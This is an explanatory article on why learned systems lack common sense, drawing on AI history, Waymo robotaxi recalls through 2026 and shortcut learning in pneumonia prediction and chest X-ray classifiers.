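# Common sense in machine learning for autonomous driving and medical diagnosis

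## What common sense is and why it is hard to give to a learned system

In artificial intelligence research, common sense means the everyday knowledge that nearly all adults share and the ability to act sensibly on it. Researchers have tried to give it to computers since the 1950s. In *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, John McCarthy (1984), who helped found the field, traced his own efforts to a 1958 paper and called a better understanding of common sense the key problem facing the field. The problem has become practical now that software drives cars on public roads and helps to diagnose patients. Most of that software is learned, meaning engineers train it on examples instead of writing out its rules. A learned system can handle thousands of ordinary cases well and then make a mistake that almost no adult would make.

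Commonsense knowledge consists of everyday facts about objects, people and consequences that nearly every adult knows and rarely states. Douglas Lenat, in *CYC* (1995), gave examples such as that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. Commonsense reasoning uses such facts to draw a sensible conclusion in a new situation. In *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, Davis and Marcus (2015) imagined a robot waiter that picks up a wine glass and finds a dead cockroach in it. A human waiter needs no rule about cockroaches in glasses, because he can work out what to do from what he knows about insects, dirt and guests.

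The line between facts and methods of reasoning is not sharp. McCarthy admitted that one programmer can build in as a method of reasoning what another writes down as a fact. Choi (2022), in *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence*, reached a similar view from work on neural networks, observing that to guess why a man is stacking kindling and logs, one mostly remembers what people do with them. The distinction is still useful because a system can hold a fact and fail to use it. Brachman and Levesque (2022), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, made this point most strongly, arguing that a machine that could win a trivia game about obvious facts might have no common sense, since common sense lies in applying the right fact at the right moment. In their view, that moment comes when routine breaks down. A person drives to work with little thought until something odd happens, then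 uses common sense to find a quick explanation or decide what to do next, and turns to slower analysis only if that fails.

Computers acquired expert knowledge before common sense. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It asked a series of questions, matched the answers against rules and recommended antibiotics. According to McCarthy, it scored higher than practising physicians and about the same as specialists in bacterial disease. Yet its ontology, the set of things it could hold information about, included bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Patients barely figured in it because the program never compared one with another. In McCarthy's example, if the user entered cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else.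 The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then. The program lacked the knowledge, obvious even to people without medical training, that a treatment has to keep the patient alive long enough to work.

McCarthy was not very worried, because a physician would read the program's advice and look elsewhere for how to treat the diarrhoea. Someone in his audience turned this into a rule of thumb that the patient is safe only if at least two of the program, the physician and the patient have common sense. A driverless taxi has no human driver to fill the physician's role.

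Robustness also differs from common sense, though engineers often discuss the two together. In *Can (Should) We Incorporate Common Sense Into AI/ML Solutions?*, Stankovic (2026) describes robustness as including measures such as cleaning the training data, training on deliberately hostile inputs and estimating uncertainty. A detector that still finds a pedestrian when there is rain on the lens is robust, but it takes common sense to see that a man waving both arms beside a wrecked car wants traffic to slow down. Similarly, a robust classifier gives the same answer when a scan is slightly blurred, but it takes common sense to ask why the scan shows two kidneys when surgeons removed one last year. Stankovic grants some overlap, since robustness also covers how a system copes with situations outside its training, but he expects that the usual robustness methods will not eliminate nonsensical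 outputs.

### How driving and diagnostic systems work

A self-driving car repeats the same cycle many times a second. Cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, record the surroundings. Perception software turns the recordings into a list of objects, each with a type, position and speed, such as a cyclist 22 metres ahead moving left at 4 metres per second. Prediction software estimates where each object may go over the next few seconds, usually as several possible paths, each with a probability. Planning software then compares possible paths for the car and picks the one with the lowest total penalty for things such as getting close to other road users, breaking traffic rules and braking hard. A controller turns the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

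The system can miss an everyday fact at any of these stages. Perception sorts objects into types its designers chose, so an object outside those types gets a wrong or vague label. Prediction may treat a child chasing a dog like any other pedestrian. A planner can receive a correct label but have no penalty that reflects what driving into that object would do. Some newer designs replace most of the cycle with a single network. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and text and outputs a planned path, and its designers hope that facts it learned from text will fill the gaps. Whatever the design, the car has an operating domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and times in which it is approved to drive itself.

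Automated diagnosis covers two different kinds of software. One kind, the classifier, takes one fixed type of input and returns a number. Developers train an image classifier on, say, a hundred thousand chest X-rays that radiologists have labelled, and for a new X-ray it returns a probability of pneumonia, such as 0.83. A risk classifier does the same with entries from a patient's record, such as age, pulse and blood tests, and estimates the chance of some event in the coming hours or years. The hospital picks a threshold above which the number triggers an alert. An ordinary classifier of this kind cannot reject a senseless input, so an X-ray classifier given a photograph of a bicycle will still return a probability of pneumonia.

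The other kind is the language model, a network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next and then trained further to answer and reason. Given a description of a case in ordinary words, it returns possible diagnoses, further questions or advice. Its training text contains far more everyday facts than any set of labelled X-rays. It can also go wrong in more ways, because it can output any text.

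### Why the knowledge is hard to supply

People don't bother to write down most of what everyone knows. Lenat thought his sample facts were unlikely to appear even in a children's encyclopedia, and that saying them to another person would probably confuse or insult them. Drivers know not to obey new traffic lights being carried to a building site on a lorry, and no driving manual needs to include this. McCarthy mentioned that a patient will not take a bad-tasting medicine unless someone convinces him that he needs it. That fact can decide whether a treatment works, but it does not belong in a table of drugs and doses. Davis and Marcus asked how often any text mentions that one should not serve a drink with a dead cockroach in it. For a system that learns from text or images, the frequency of a fact is therefore a poor guide to its importance.

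Facts of this sort also have exceptions, and nobody can list them all. Lenat observed that people can usually see one another's noses but not one another's hearts, yet a surgeon can see a patient's heart during heart surgery. A driver should keep out of the oncoming lane unless a fallen tree blocks her own. Even then, she should wait if a car is coming the other way, unless a police officer has stopped it to let her through. These are default rules, which hold unless an exception is known, and whose conclusions may have to be withdrawn when new facts are learned. McCarthy used his own car as an example. If you know that he has one, you may think of asking him for a ride. You drop the idea when you learn that the car is being repaired, and return to it when you learn that it will be ready in half an hour.

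Classical deductive logic cannot withdraw a conclusion when premises are added, but McCarthy and others devised formal systems that can, and programmers have put default rules into working software. A program can therefore represent an exception, but somebody has to supply it. Choi objects that formal logic assumes an oracle that supplies all the variables and rules in advance, and no such oracle exists. It is also unclear how broad a rule should be. Davis and Marcus give the example of sticking a pin into a carrot, which leaves a hole in the carrot but not in the pin. A rule about pins and carrots is too narrow to be useful, but one about sharp things and softer things also covers pushing a pin into water, where the hole closes at once.

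Context can also reverse the right answer while the thing in view stays the same. A person standing at the edge of the lane with one arm raised may be hailing a taxi, directing traffic around roadworks, or trying to stop the car before it reaches a hazard it has not detected, and the car should respond differently in each case. Stankovic describes an assistant for ambulance crews that suggests oxygen, an intravenous drip and having the patient stand up. He offers the last as a possible piece of nonsense, and for an unconscious patient it plainly is. But clinicians do ask a patient who complains of dizziness to stand, to see whether the blood pressure drops. If that patient then goes into cardiac arrest, the whole list has to change. Lenat's team dealt with context by tagging each statement with the circumstances in which it holds, so that a rule about looking at people during conversation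 does not apply to someone who is driving. The program still has to work out which circumstances it is in.

Learned systems have a further difficulty of their own. To train a classifier, developers adjust its parameters θ so as to make the following quantity small:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the i-th training example, $y_i$ is its label, and $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the network gives to that label. The formula doesn't include why the label is correct, so any feature that helps to predict the label lowers $L$. Such features include shortcuts, which predict the right answer in the training data for a reason unrelated to the task. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine. The look of a portable X-ray then predicts pneumonia, and training will favour a network that responds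 to it. Or suppose pedestrians in a set of street scenes nearly always stand on pavements and marked crossings. Painted stripes then help to predict "pedestrian", and the network may give that label too low a probability when a person crosses an unlit dual carriageway.

In the Winograd Schema Challenge, a program reads that the councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence, and has to say who "they" are. The answer changes if "feared" is replaced with "advocated". The designers thought that only commonsense reasoning could settle such questions. Language models then did well by using statistics of how words occur together, and Leora Morgenstern, who had worked on the challenge, told Communications of the ACM that the original belief had been wrong. She added that those statistics do reflect some commonsense knowledge. It is therefore not always possible to separate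 a shortcut from real knowledge.

The averaging in the formula also gives rare situations little weight. If a system always gets wrong a situation that makes up one in 100,000 examples, it loses only 0.001 percentage points of accuracy. Yet a fleet of cars that handles a million scenes a day will meet that situation about ten times a day. Davis and Marcus use the term "long tail" for the many situations that are individually rare but together common enough to matter. They blame the long tail for a familiar pattern in artificial intelligence, in which a project quickly reaches a mediocre level and then improves very slowly.

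### Is general common sense intractable?

Stankovic combines several of these difficulties in one argument, which starts with a person dropping something. A system with a fact about gravity may conclude that the object falls quickly to the ground, but that conclusion can fail in different ways depending on the circumstances. If the person is lying in bed, the object falls a few centimetres onto the blanket. In an orbiting spacecraft, it floats beside him. If he is scuba diving, a lead weight sinks more slowly than it would fall through air, and a cork rises. If he is jumping on a trampoline, the object may well bounce back, and a feather dropped on a windy day comes down slowly and lands somewhere else. The system gets these cases wrong because it lacks a description of the scene, even though its physics is correct.

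Stankovic argues more generally that what counts as sensible depends on domain, culture, personal beliefs, age, location, current events, emotions and an endless list of other factors. Because these factors interact, a system cannot deal with them one at a time, and the number of cases to consider grows exponentially. With n yes-or-no factors there are $2^n$ combinations, which is 64 for the six in the dropped-object story and more than a billion for thirty. In complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, a problem is called intractable when the time to solve it grows exponentially with its size. Stankovic concludes that general common sense is intractable in this sense.

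He postulates this, in his own word, and does not prove it. A proof would need an exact statement of the problem, which is hard to give when people disagree about which answers are sensible, and then an argument that no method can solve it quickly. A large number of cases does not prove this, because a method may not need to examine them one by one. Twenty playing cards can lie in about 2.4 quintillion orders, yet a standard sorting method puts them in sequence with at most 69 comparisons. The dropped object is partly similar, since gravity, buoyancy, air resistance and a little elasticity cover all six of Stankovic's variations and their combinations. Cyc, the knowledge base that Lenat's team built by hand, also used general rules to cover many cases. It included about a thousand occupations, and a single statement that occupations rarely overlap saved the team from writing another million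 rules such as "surgeons are rarely masons".

A weaker version of the argument holds. A system can use mechanics to work out what happens to an object dropped under water, but not to find out that the person is under water, and no theory as compact as mechanics exists for beliefs, customs or moods. People cope with all this, so a useful amount of common sense is possible with finite resources. But they cope by guessing and are sometimes wrong, so their success does not show that the general problem is tractable. Stankovic notes that engineers deal with intractable problems every day by using rules of thumb, approximations or a narrower version of the task, and he would like to see the same done for common sense. He writes that it is an open question whether a system could guarantee sensible answers for even one narrow class of problems.

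### Cyc and DARPA's programme

Cyc was the largest attempt to supply the missing knowledge by hand. Lenat began it with Mary Shepherd in 1984. The reasoning was that a program cannot learn much from text until it already knows a good deal, because new things are learned by building on what is already known. The plan was for people to write the first million facts and for software to learn the rest by reading, starting in the mid-1990s. By 1995, after a person-century of work, the team had entered about a million statements using some 100,000 concepts. It had given up on numerical probabilities for most of the statements, because nobody knew them, and marked those statements as true by default. The program settled conflicts by weighing arguments for and against.

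Lenat wrote that year that his hopes for the next decade were very high. Twenty years later, Davis and Marcus found it hard to say what the project had achieved. Its original goal of encoding 400 encyclopedia articles, along with everything a reader needs to know to understand them, had silently disappeared, and nobody had published a systematic evaluation. The free version of 2012 held about two million facts, most of which simply stated what category something belongs to. Yuxi Liu, in an essay that the blog mjtsai (2025) quoted under the title *Obituary for Cyc*, put the final size at roughly 30 million assertions, after $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, and judged that the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came. Lenat's company did find paying customers for military and medical uses. Cyc is good evidence that writing down common sense is slow and expensive, but outsiders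 never got to measure how well the result works.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried again in 2018, and MIT Technology Review's *The US military wants to teach AI some basic common sense* gave self-driving cars and medical diagnosis among the reasons why the failures had become serious. In its call for proposals, *Machine Common Sense (MCS)* (2018), DARPA wrote that logic-based systems had proved brittle and that systems which collected facts from the Web could do little more than look up answers. It planned four years of work, in which some teams would build models that learn from experience as infants do, aiming for the abilities of an 18-month-old. The tests, taken from developmental psychology, would show a model a video of an impossible event and measure whether it registers a violated expectation, as babies do. Other teams would build systems that read the Web and answer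 everyday questions as well as an average American adult.

The question-answering work went faster than planned. About a year in, some teams had already reached most of the programme's goals on existing tests. Matt Turek, who ran the programme, told Communications of the ACM that large language models had driven the gains, but that this did not mean the models had learned common sense. The infant work progressed less evenly. DARPA (2022) reported improvements in robotic systems trained only in simulation. A year later, *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023) compared infants with neural networks on their understanding of other people's actions and reported that the networks had failed to capture what the infants knew. Those networks are now several generations old, so the result does not show how current models would perform.

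## What recent robotaxi failures show

Crash investigations and recall filings, though incomplete, often show whether a self-driving car's software failed to detect something, predicted its movement wrongly, or prioritized the wrong thing. It is harder to tell whether the software lacked any understanding of the situation, because that would also appear as an error in detection, prediction or prioritization.

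### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found from the car's data that radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was then roughly 110 metres away, travelling at about 44 mph, and could have stopped in about a third of that distance.

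Uber's software kept changing its label for the woman crossing the road, between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. At each change it dropped the positions recorded under the previous label, so it could not work out that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB found that the design did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber's engineers had built in a one-second delay before emergency braking to stop false alarms from making the car brake hard. They relied on the safety driver to step in, but the driver was looking at her phone. The NTSB gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause and also blamed Uber's weak safety procedures.

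Adults know that people cross roads outside crosswalks, so the crash looks like a clear case of missing commonsense knowledge. It was also a design fault that engineers could fix. Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. The company told the NTSB that when it ran the recorded data through the new version, the software identified Herzberg and began braking about four seconds before impact.

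### Cars that stopped for a school bus and drove on

Most of the recent cases come from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. When Waymo decides that its software has a safety defect, it files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US. Waymo owns the cars and updates them itself, so they do not go back to a workshop. In its school bus, flood and freeway construction reports, Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect empty, so outsiders know about the causes only from a few sentences elsewhere on the form.

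The earlier recalls were for fairly narrow faults. In December 2023 two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and the software mispredicted where it would go. In 2024 a Waymo car drove into a telephone pole in an alley because the software underestimated the damage from hitting it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covered 1,212 cars that could drive into gates and chains because they ran older software.

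The school bus recall is more revealing. When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm, and other drivers must wait because a child may be about to cross. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that this feature caused no problems with stopped school buses until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path while the arm was still out.

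NHTSA opened an investigation that October after a driverless Waymo car crossed in front of a school bus, close to students who were getting off, then drove the length of the bus's left side and past its stop arm. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and the agency judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Perception worked in the cases Waymo described, since the cars slowed or stopped for the bus. Prediction then went wrong, and the planner ranked moving out of the way above waiting. A human driver would hardly need to compare the two, because she knows that the bus has stopped on purpose to let children get off and cross, so no one is holding it up. The software applied its default rule about not blocking buses in a case where the reason for the rule was absent.

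Waymo updated the software on all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. According to NHTSA, the new software no longer prioritizes moving aside over staying put for a school bus with its lights flashing or its arm out, and it includes some other improvements around school buses. The update mainly corrects how the cars rank those two actions. Waymo did not say whether the cars still sometimes wrongly conclude that they are blocking a stationary bus. If they do, the same error could affect how they behave around other vehicles that have stopped on purpose.

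The incidents continued after the repair. According to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*, the Austin school district reported five violations in November and another on 1 December. Some of the November violations may have happened before every car had the update, but the December one happened after. Almost a year later, NHTSA opened a new query into whether the repair was adequate. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

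Most of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after the software repair, but whether they became less frequent depends on the exact numbers, and the total is not public. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and NHTSA opened its query nearly 51 weeks after that. If its count covers the whole period, an even split of incidents before and after the repair would mean that the weekly rate had fallen by about four-fifths. If nine in ten came after the repair, the rate would have risen. The blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) also reports Waymo's statement that it has received no citations since March. This suggests later improvement, though a car can pass a bus illegally without anyone issuing a citation. The query does establish that the behaviour continued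 after a repair that Waymo had validated and reported as complete.

### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Quartz (2026) reported that this happened in San Antonio during extreme weather. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The recall covered 3,791 cars whose software might slow down but not stop for such water on faster roads.

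The car saw the water and labelled it as possibly too deep to drive through, so the fault lies further along. Waymo has not explained it, but a simple model shows how it could arise. Suppose the planner puts the chance that the water is too deep at $p$, the cost of driving into deep water at $C_w$ and the cost of stopping in a fast lane, where another car may run into the back, at $C_s$. It drives on whenever

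$$p \cdot C_w < C_s$$

With $C_w = 100$ and $C_s = 15$, a planner drives on if it estimates a 10 per cent chance of deep water and stops if it estimates 20 per cent. A planner could therefore drive into deep water because it underestimates the depth or the damage, or because it overestimates the danger of stopping. Slowing down is a reasonable compromise for a large puddle but a poor one for a submerged road, where the car still reaches deep water.

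An engineer could correct any of those three numbers without giving the software an understanding of floods. A sensible driver can work out the numbers for herself. She has heard the rain all afternoon, she may notice that the road dips or that the kerb has disappeared, and she knows that nobody can judge depth from the surface. But people drive into flood water often enough that the US National Weather Service runs a campaign with the slogan "Turn Around Don't Drown". This failure is therefore weaker evidence of a gap between machines and people than it first appears.

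Waymo immediately responded by keeping its cars away from places and weather with a higher risk of flooding on high-speed roads. The company wrote that it was still developing a final remedy, and NHTSA replied that it required an amended report describing the remedy.

### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway cases are the most useful for judging repairs because Waymo tried several repairs. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company listed one event on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April in which its cars in Phoenix did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. Road authorities had planned these closures. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, including improving how its cars noticed and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure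 and entered lanes with active construction.

Waymo attributed the Bay Area events to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, told The Washington Times (2026) that it "started freaking out" as it approached a merge of several lanes. His account fits the first explanation. If a planner penalises being close to other cars heavily and crossing a line of cones only lightly, the empty lane behind the cones becomes the lowest-penalty way out of a tight merge, even though a human driver would understand that the lane is empty because people are working in it.

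NHTSA received Waymo's report on 17 June, and Waymo amended it on 2 July. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for its remote staff to help a car that had entered a construction zone. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June and had updated all 3,871 cars by 29 June.

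Waymo later reported at least eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October, three months after the repair, and 6 November, according to the official report of the second freeway recall, number 26E086 (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). On 6 November Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". A few days later, three more cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) dates these incidents to 9 November.

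California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, gave a different date from Waymo's for an incident with three cars. In Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the DMV said the cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. If both dates are right, there were two such incidents, one just before the November update and one just after it. If the DMV and Waymo were describing the same incident, one of the dates is wrong, and whether the incident is evidence that the update failed depends on which date is right.

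Starting 11 November, the department barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard". A department spokesperson told KQED that the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed 18 May (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*). Waymo replied that the incidents on US 101 caused no collisions or injuries. It then took its cars off freeways nationwide, which affected five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

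Waymo filed the second freeway recall on 19 November and announced it the next day. It covers 4,488 cars that use the fifth or sixth generation of the driving system. Rivers reported that, at the end of November, the company was still working on a remedy and keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

### Police who direct traffic

The other incident behind California's decision happened on 6 November, when a Waymo car on Highway 280 in San Francisco tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles running a traffic break. In a traffic break, a police car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, usually so that somebody can clear debris or deal with a crash ahead. The Waymo car went briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it, according to Rivers.

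The June repair improved the response to emergency vehicles, but according to NHTSA, this applied when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A traffic break can happen anywhere on a freeway. Waymo has not published what the software detected on Highway 280, so the limit on the June repair may not have affected the car's behaviour. Still, a person who had learned to stay behind police at roadworks would not need separate training to do the same on the open road.

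Waymo filed another recall on 19 November, over its cars' behavior at intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports the company's account of a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Together, the two accounts suggest that the car stopped as directed but moved off when it could no longer see the officer. Waymo finished the repair on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

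The basic knowledge missing here is that an instruction to stop stays in force until someone lifts it, even if the person who gave it is no longer visible. Programmers can easily build a version of this rule, for example by having the car store the last signal for a set number of seconds. Choosing that number is harder, because the car will move while the officer is still holding traffic if the time is too short, and block the junction after the officer has left if it is too long.

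The table below sets out where each case went wrong. Its last column gives the fact that a person would have used.

| Case | Seeing | Predicting | Ranking priorities | What a person would have known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Label kept changing | Missed her path across the road | Delayed emergency braking by a second | People cross where there is no crosswalk |
| School bus, 2025 | Worked | Calculated that the car was blocking the bus | Put moving aside above waiting | The bus has stopped so that children can cross |
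| Flood, April 2026 | Detected the water | Unknown | Slowed but did not stop | Nobody can judge depth from the surface |
| Freeway works, April and May 2026 | Missed signs in Phoenix; unclear in the Bay Area | Unknown | Possibly put other hazards above the closure | A lane behind cones is empty because people work there |
| Closed lanes, October and November 2026 | Recognised closures poorly | Unknown | Failed to avoid them | The same |
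| Traffic break, November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Police weaving across every lane want traffic to stay behind |
| Hand signals, November 2026 | Lost sight of the officer | Unknown | Unknown | An order to stop holds until someone lifts it |

### Separate defects or one missing understanding?

Waymo treats each of these failures as a separate defect with its own repair. A spokesperson told Gizmodo, in a statement quoted by Wilkins, that the November recalls were "standard steps" in refining the technology as it takes on more complex driving. The table gives this view some support. The faults arose at different stages, and nothing in the filings connects the hand signals to the flood. The school bus fault appeared with one release, although the feature behind it had existed before. The earlier software presumably had no better understanding of children and buses, yet by Waymo's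 account it did not make this mistake. The later recalls also did not involve towed trucks, poles or gates, the subjects of the earlier ones.

The opposing view is that the cars lack an understanding that people bring to all these situations. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, argues that driving is social behaviour as much as rule-following, and that people improvise order when the usual rules break down. His best evidence is his own first traffic break. He had just moved to California and had never heard of the practice, but when police swerved in front of him with their lights on, he slowed down and stayed behind them. Brachman and Levesque think common sense takes over from routine at moments like this.

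Hogan nevertheless ends up close to Waymo's position. He lists further complications, such as an impostor waving cars through a red light, or a police diversion onto a freeway where the car is not allowed to drive. He expects companies to solve them one at a time, "recall by recall", much as people learn from experience. The comparison is only partly fair, since Hogan handled his first traffic break sensibly without having learned from an earlier one. Drivers are expected to handle new situations without first getting each one wrong.

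The two readings also conflict less than they seem to. Any computer error has a specific technical cause, so finding one does not show that the system had understanding. Nor does a mistake that looks stupid show a general lack of understanding. It is more useful to check whether a repair also helps in similar situations that nobody listed. It should if it supplied the reason for a rule, but not if it only corrected a listed situation.

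Waymo's disclosures suggest narrow repairs. One remedy deals with school buses, and the June improvement around emergency vehicles deals with construction zones. But a one-paragraph description on a form may leave out a lot. Some changes could have involved retraining a network on many varied examples, which might improve its behaviour well beyond the case named in the filing.

The recurrences are stronger evidence, and the freeway ones are the strongest. Cars entered closed lanes after the operational changes of April, after the software update of June and, if Waymo's dates are right, within days of the update of 6 November. Cones and closure signs are common on American freeways, so these weren't new surprises from the long tail, and Waymo's engineers knew by May exactly what they were trying to prevent. Anyone who attributes the failures to separate defects has to explain why the same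 behaviour kept coming back.

One possible explanation is that recognising a closure may be a hard perception problem, since crews lay out cones in many patterns, by day and at night, and a gap between two cones can look like an opening. Each update could then fix some layouts and miss others even if the system understood what cones are for. There were also more cars on the road to encounter closures, since the December 2025 recall covered 3,067 cars and the November 2026 recalls covered 4,488. Nobody outside the company knows how many closures the cars passed correctly. Eight incidents in five weeks would be a much higher failure rate if the cars had met a hundred closures than if they had met fifty thousand.

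Comparisons with human drivers also need care. Before deciding on the school bus recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses, which they do for familiar reasons such as impatience or a glance at a phone. Waymo also maintains that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. But a driver who passes a bus because he is late doesn't think he is helping the bus. His mistake is easier to foresee, and a fine may deter him. The robotaxi's mistake came from a software release that went to the whole fleet, so every car could start making it in the same week.

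Another collision raises the question of common sense, though it involved no obvious defect. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit and injured a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked car near an elementary school in Santa Monica. NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the Waymo car had been driving cautiously enough for a street beside a school at drop-off time. Fast braking does not settle that question, because a careful driver slows down there before any child appears, knowing what children do and why the cars are double-parked.

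The evidence best supports the conclusion that Waymo's repairs have not reliably prevented other incidents of the same kind. It does not establish that a single missing faculty explains all the failures, because the filings contain too little about causes and at least the school bus fault had a specific trigger that engineers could find. There is even less support for treating the failures as unrelated defects that each end with a repair, because on freeways the behaviour returned after repairs aimed directly at it. To show that the cause is missing understanding and not poor detection of cones, outsiders would need Waymo's internal record of each event, especially whether the software had marked the lane as closed before the car drove into it.

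## What failures in automated diagnosis show

Researchers can trace the failures of diagnostic models more closely than outsiders can trace Waymo's, because they can often inspect the training data, rerun a model on an altered image, and ask a clinician for the right answer. Their work shows that the typical mistake has changed. Older classifiers did well in testing by relying on patterns that were useless or dangerous in practice. Language models usually have the medical knowledge but misjudge the patient's situation.

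### Asthma as a sign of low risk

In the mid-1990s, researchers at several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recounted in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one data set, the neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. AUC is the chance that a model rates a random patient who died as riskier than a random patient who survived, so guessing gives 0.5.

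Another program in the project learned readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, remarked that nobody needs a medical background to question this. The team asked its doctors, who regarded asthma as a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. This prompt care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

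The data described the patients and recorded who died, but left out the treatment in between. The models therefore estimated the first of these probabilities, while a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs the second:

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, usual care}) \qquad P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, sent home})$$

Suppose pneumonia patients with asthma have a 5 per cent risk of dying with the intensive care they usually receive and a 25 per cent risk without it. About 11 per cent of all the patients in one of the data sets died, so asthma would look protective, and a hospital that trusted the model would send home people who needed intensive care. More records from the same hospitals would only make the estimate of the risk with usual care more precise. Testing on held-out patients would not expose the problem either, because those patients had received the same care. The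 pattern is an error only if someone uses it to decide who needs treatment. Caruana pointed out that an insurer setting aside money for future costs would want the risk with usual care.

The team assumed that the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and perhaps others that nobody could see. Pregnant women, for example, might also have survived more often because doctors treated them aggressively. The team decided not to use the networks on patients. That caution looks justified. Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on 14,199 of the patients, and it also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk. It rated patients as safer if nobody had measured their blood urea, apparently because doctors tend not to order that test for people who look healthy. An expert can correct such a model by hand but has to notice the error first.

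### X-ray classifiers that recognised the hospital

With images, a shortcut can be something no doctor would consider information about the patient. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2 per cent of the NIH images. Mount Sinai had many portable X-rays of very ill inpatients, and its pneumonia labels were also more likely to include possible cases.

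A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH scored an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. The combined score is higher because recognising the hospital helps predict pneumonia. In about 73 per cent of random pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without, drawn from the combined set, the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

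The researchers then checked whether a network could tell the hospitals apart, and it identified 99.95 per cent of the NIH images correctly. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but most other regions of the image also helped identify the hospital. A network could also separate Mount Sinai's emergency department images from its inpatient images without a mistake. The researchers found out why only when they looked through the images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images had inverted colours.

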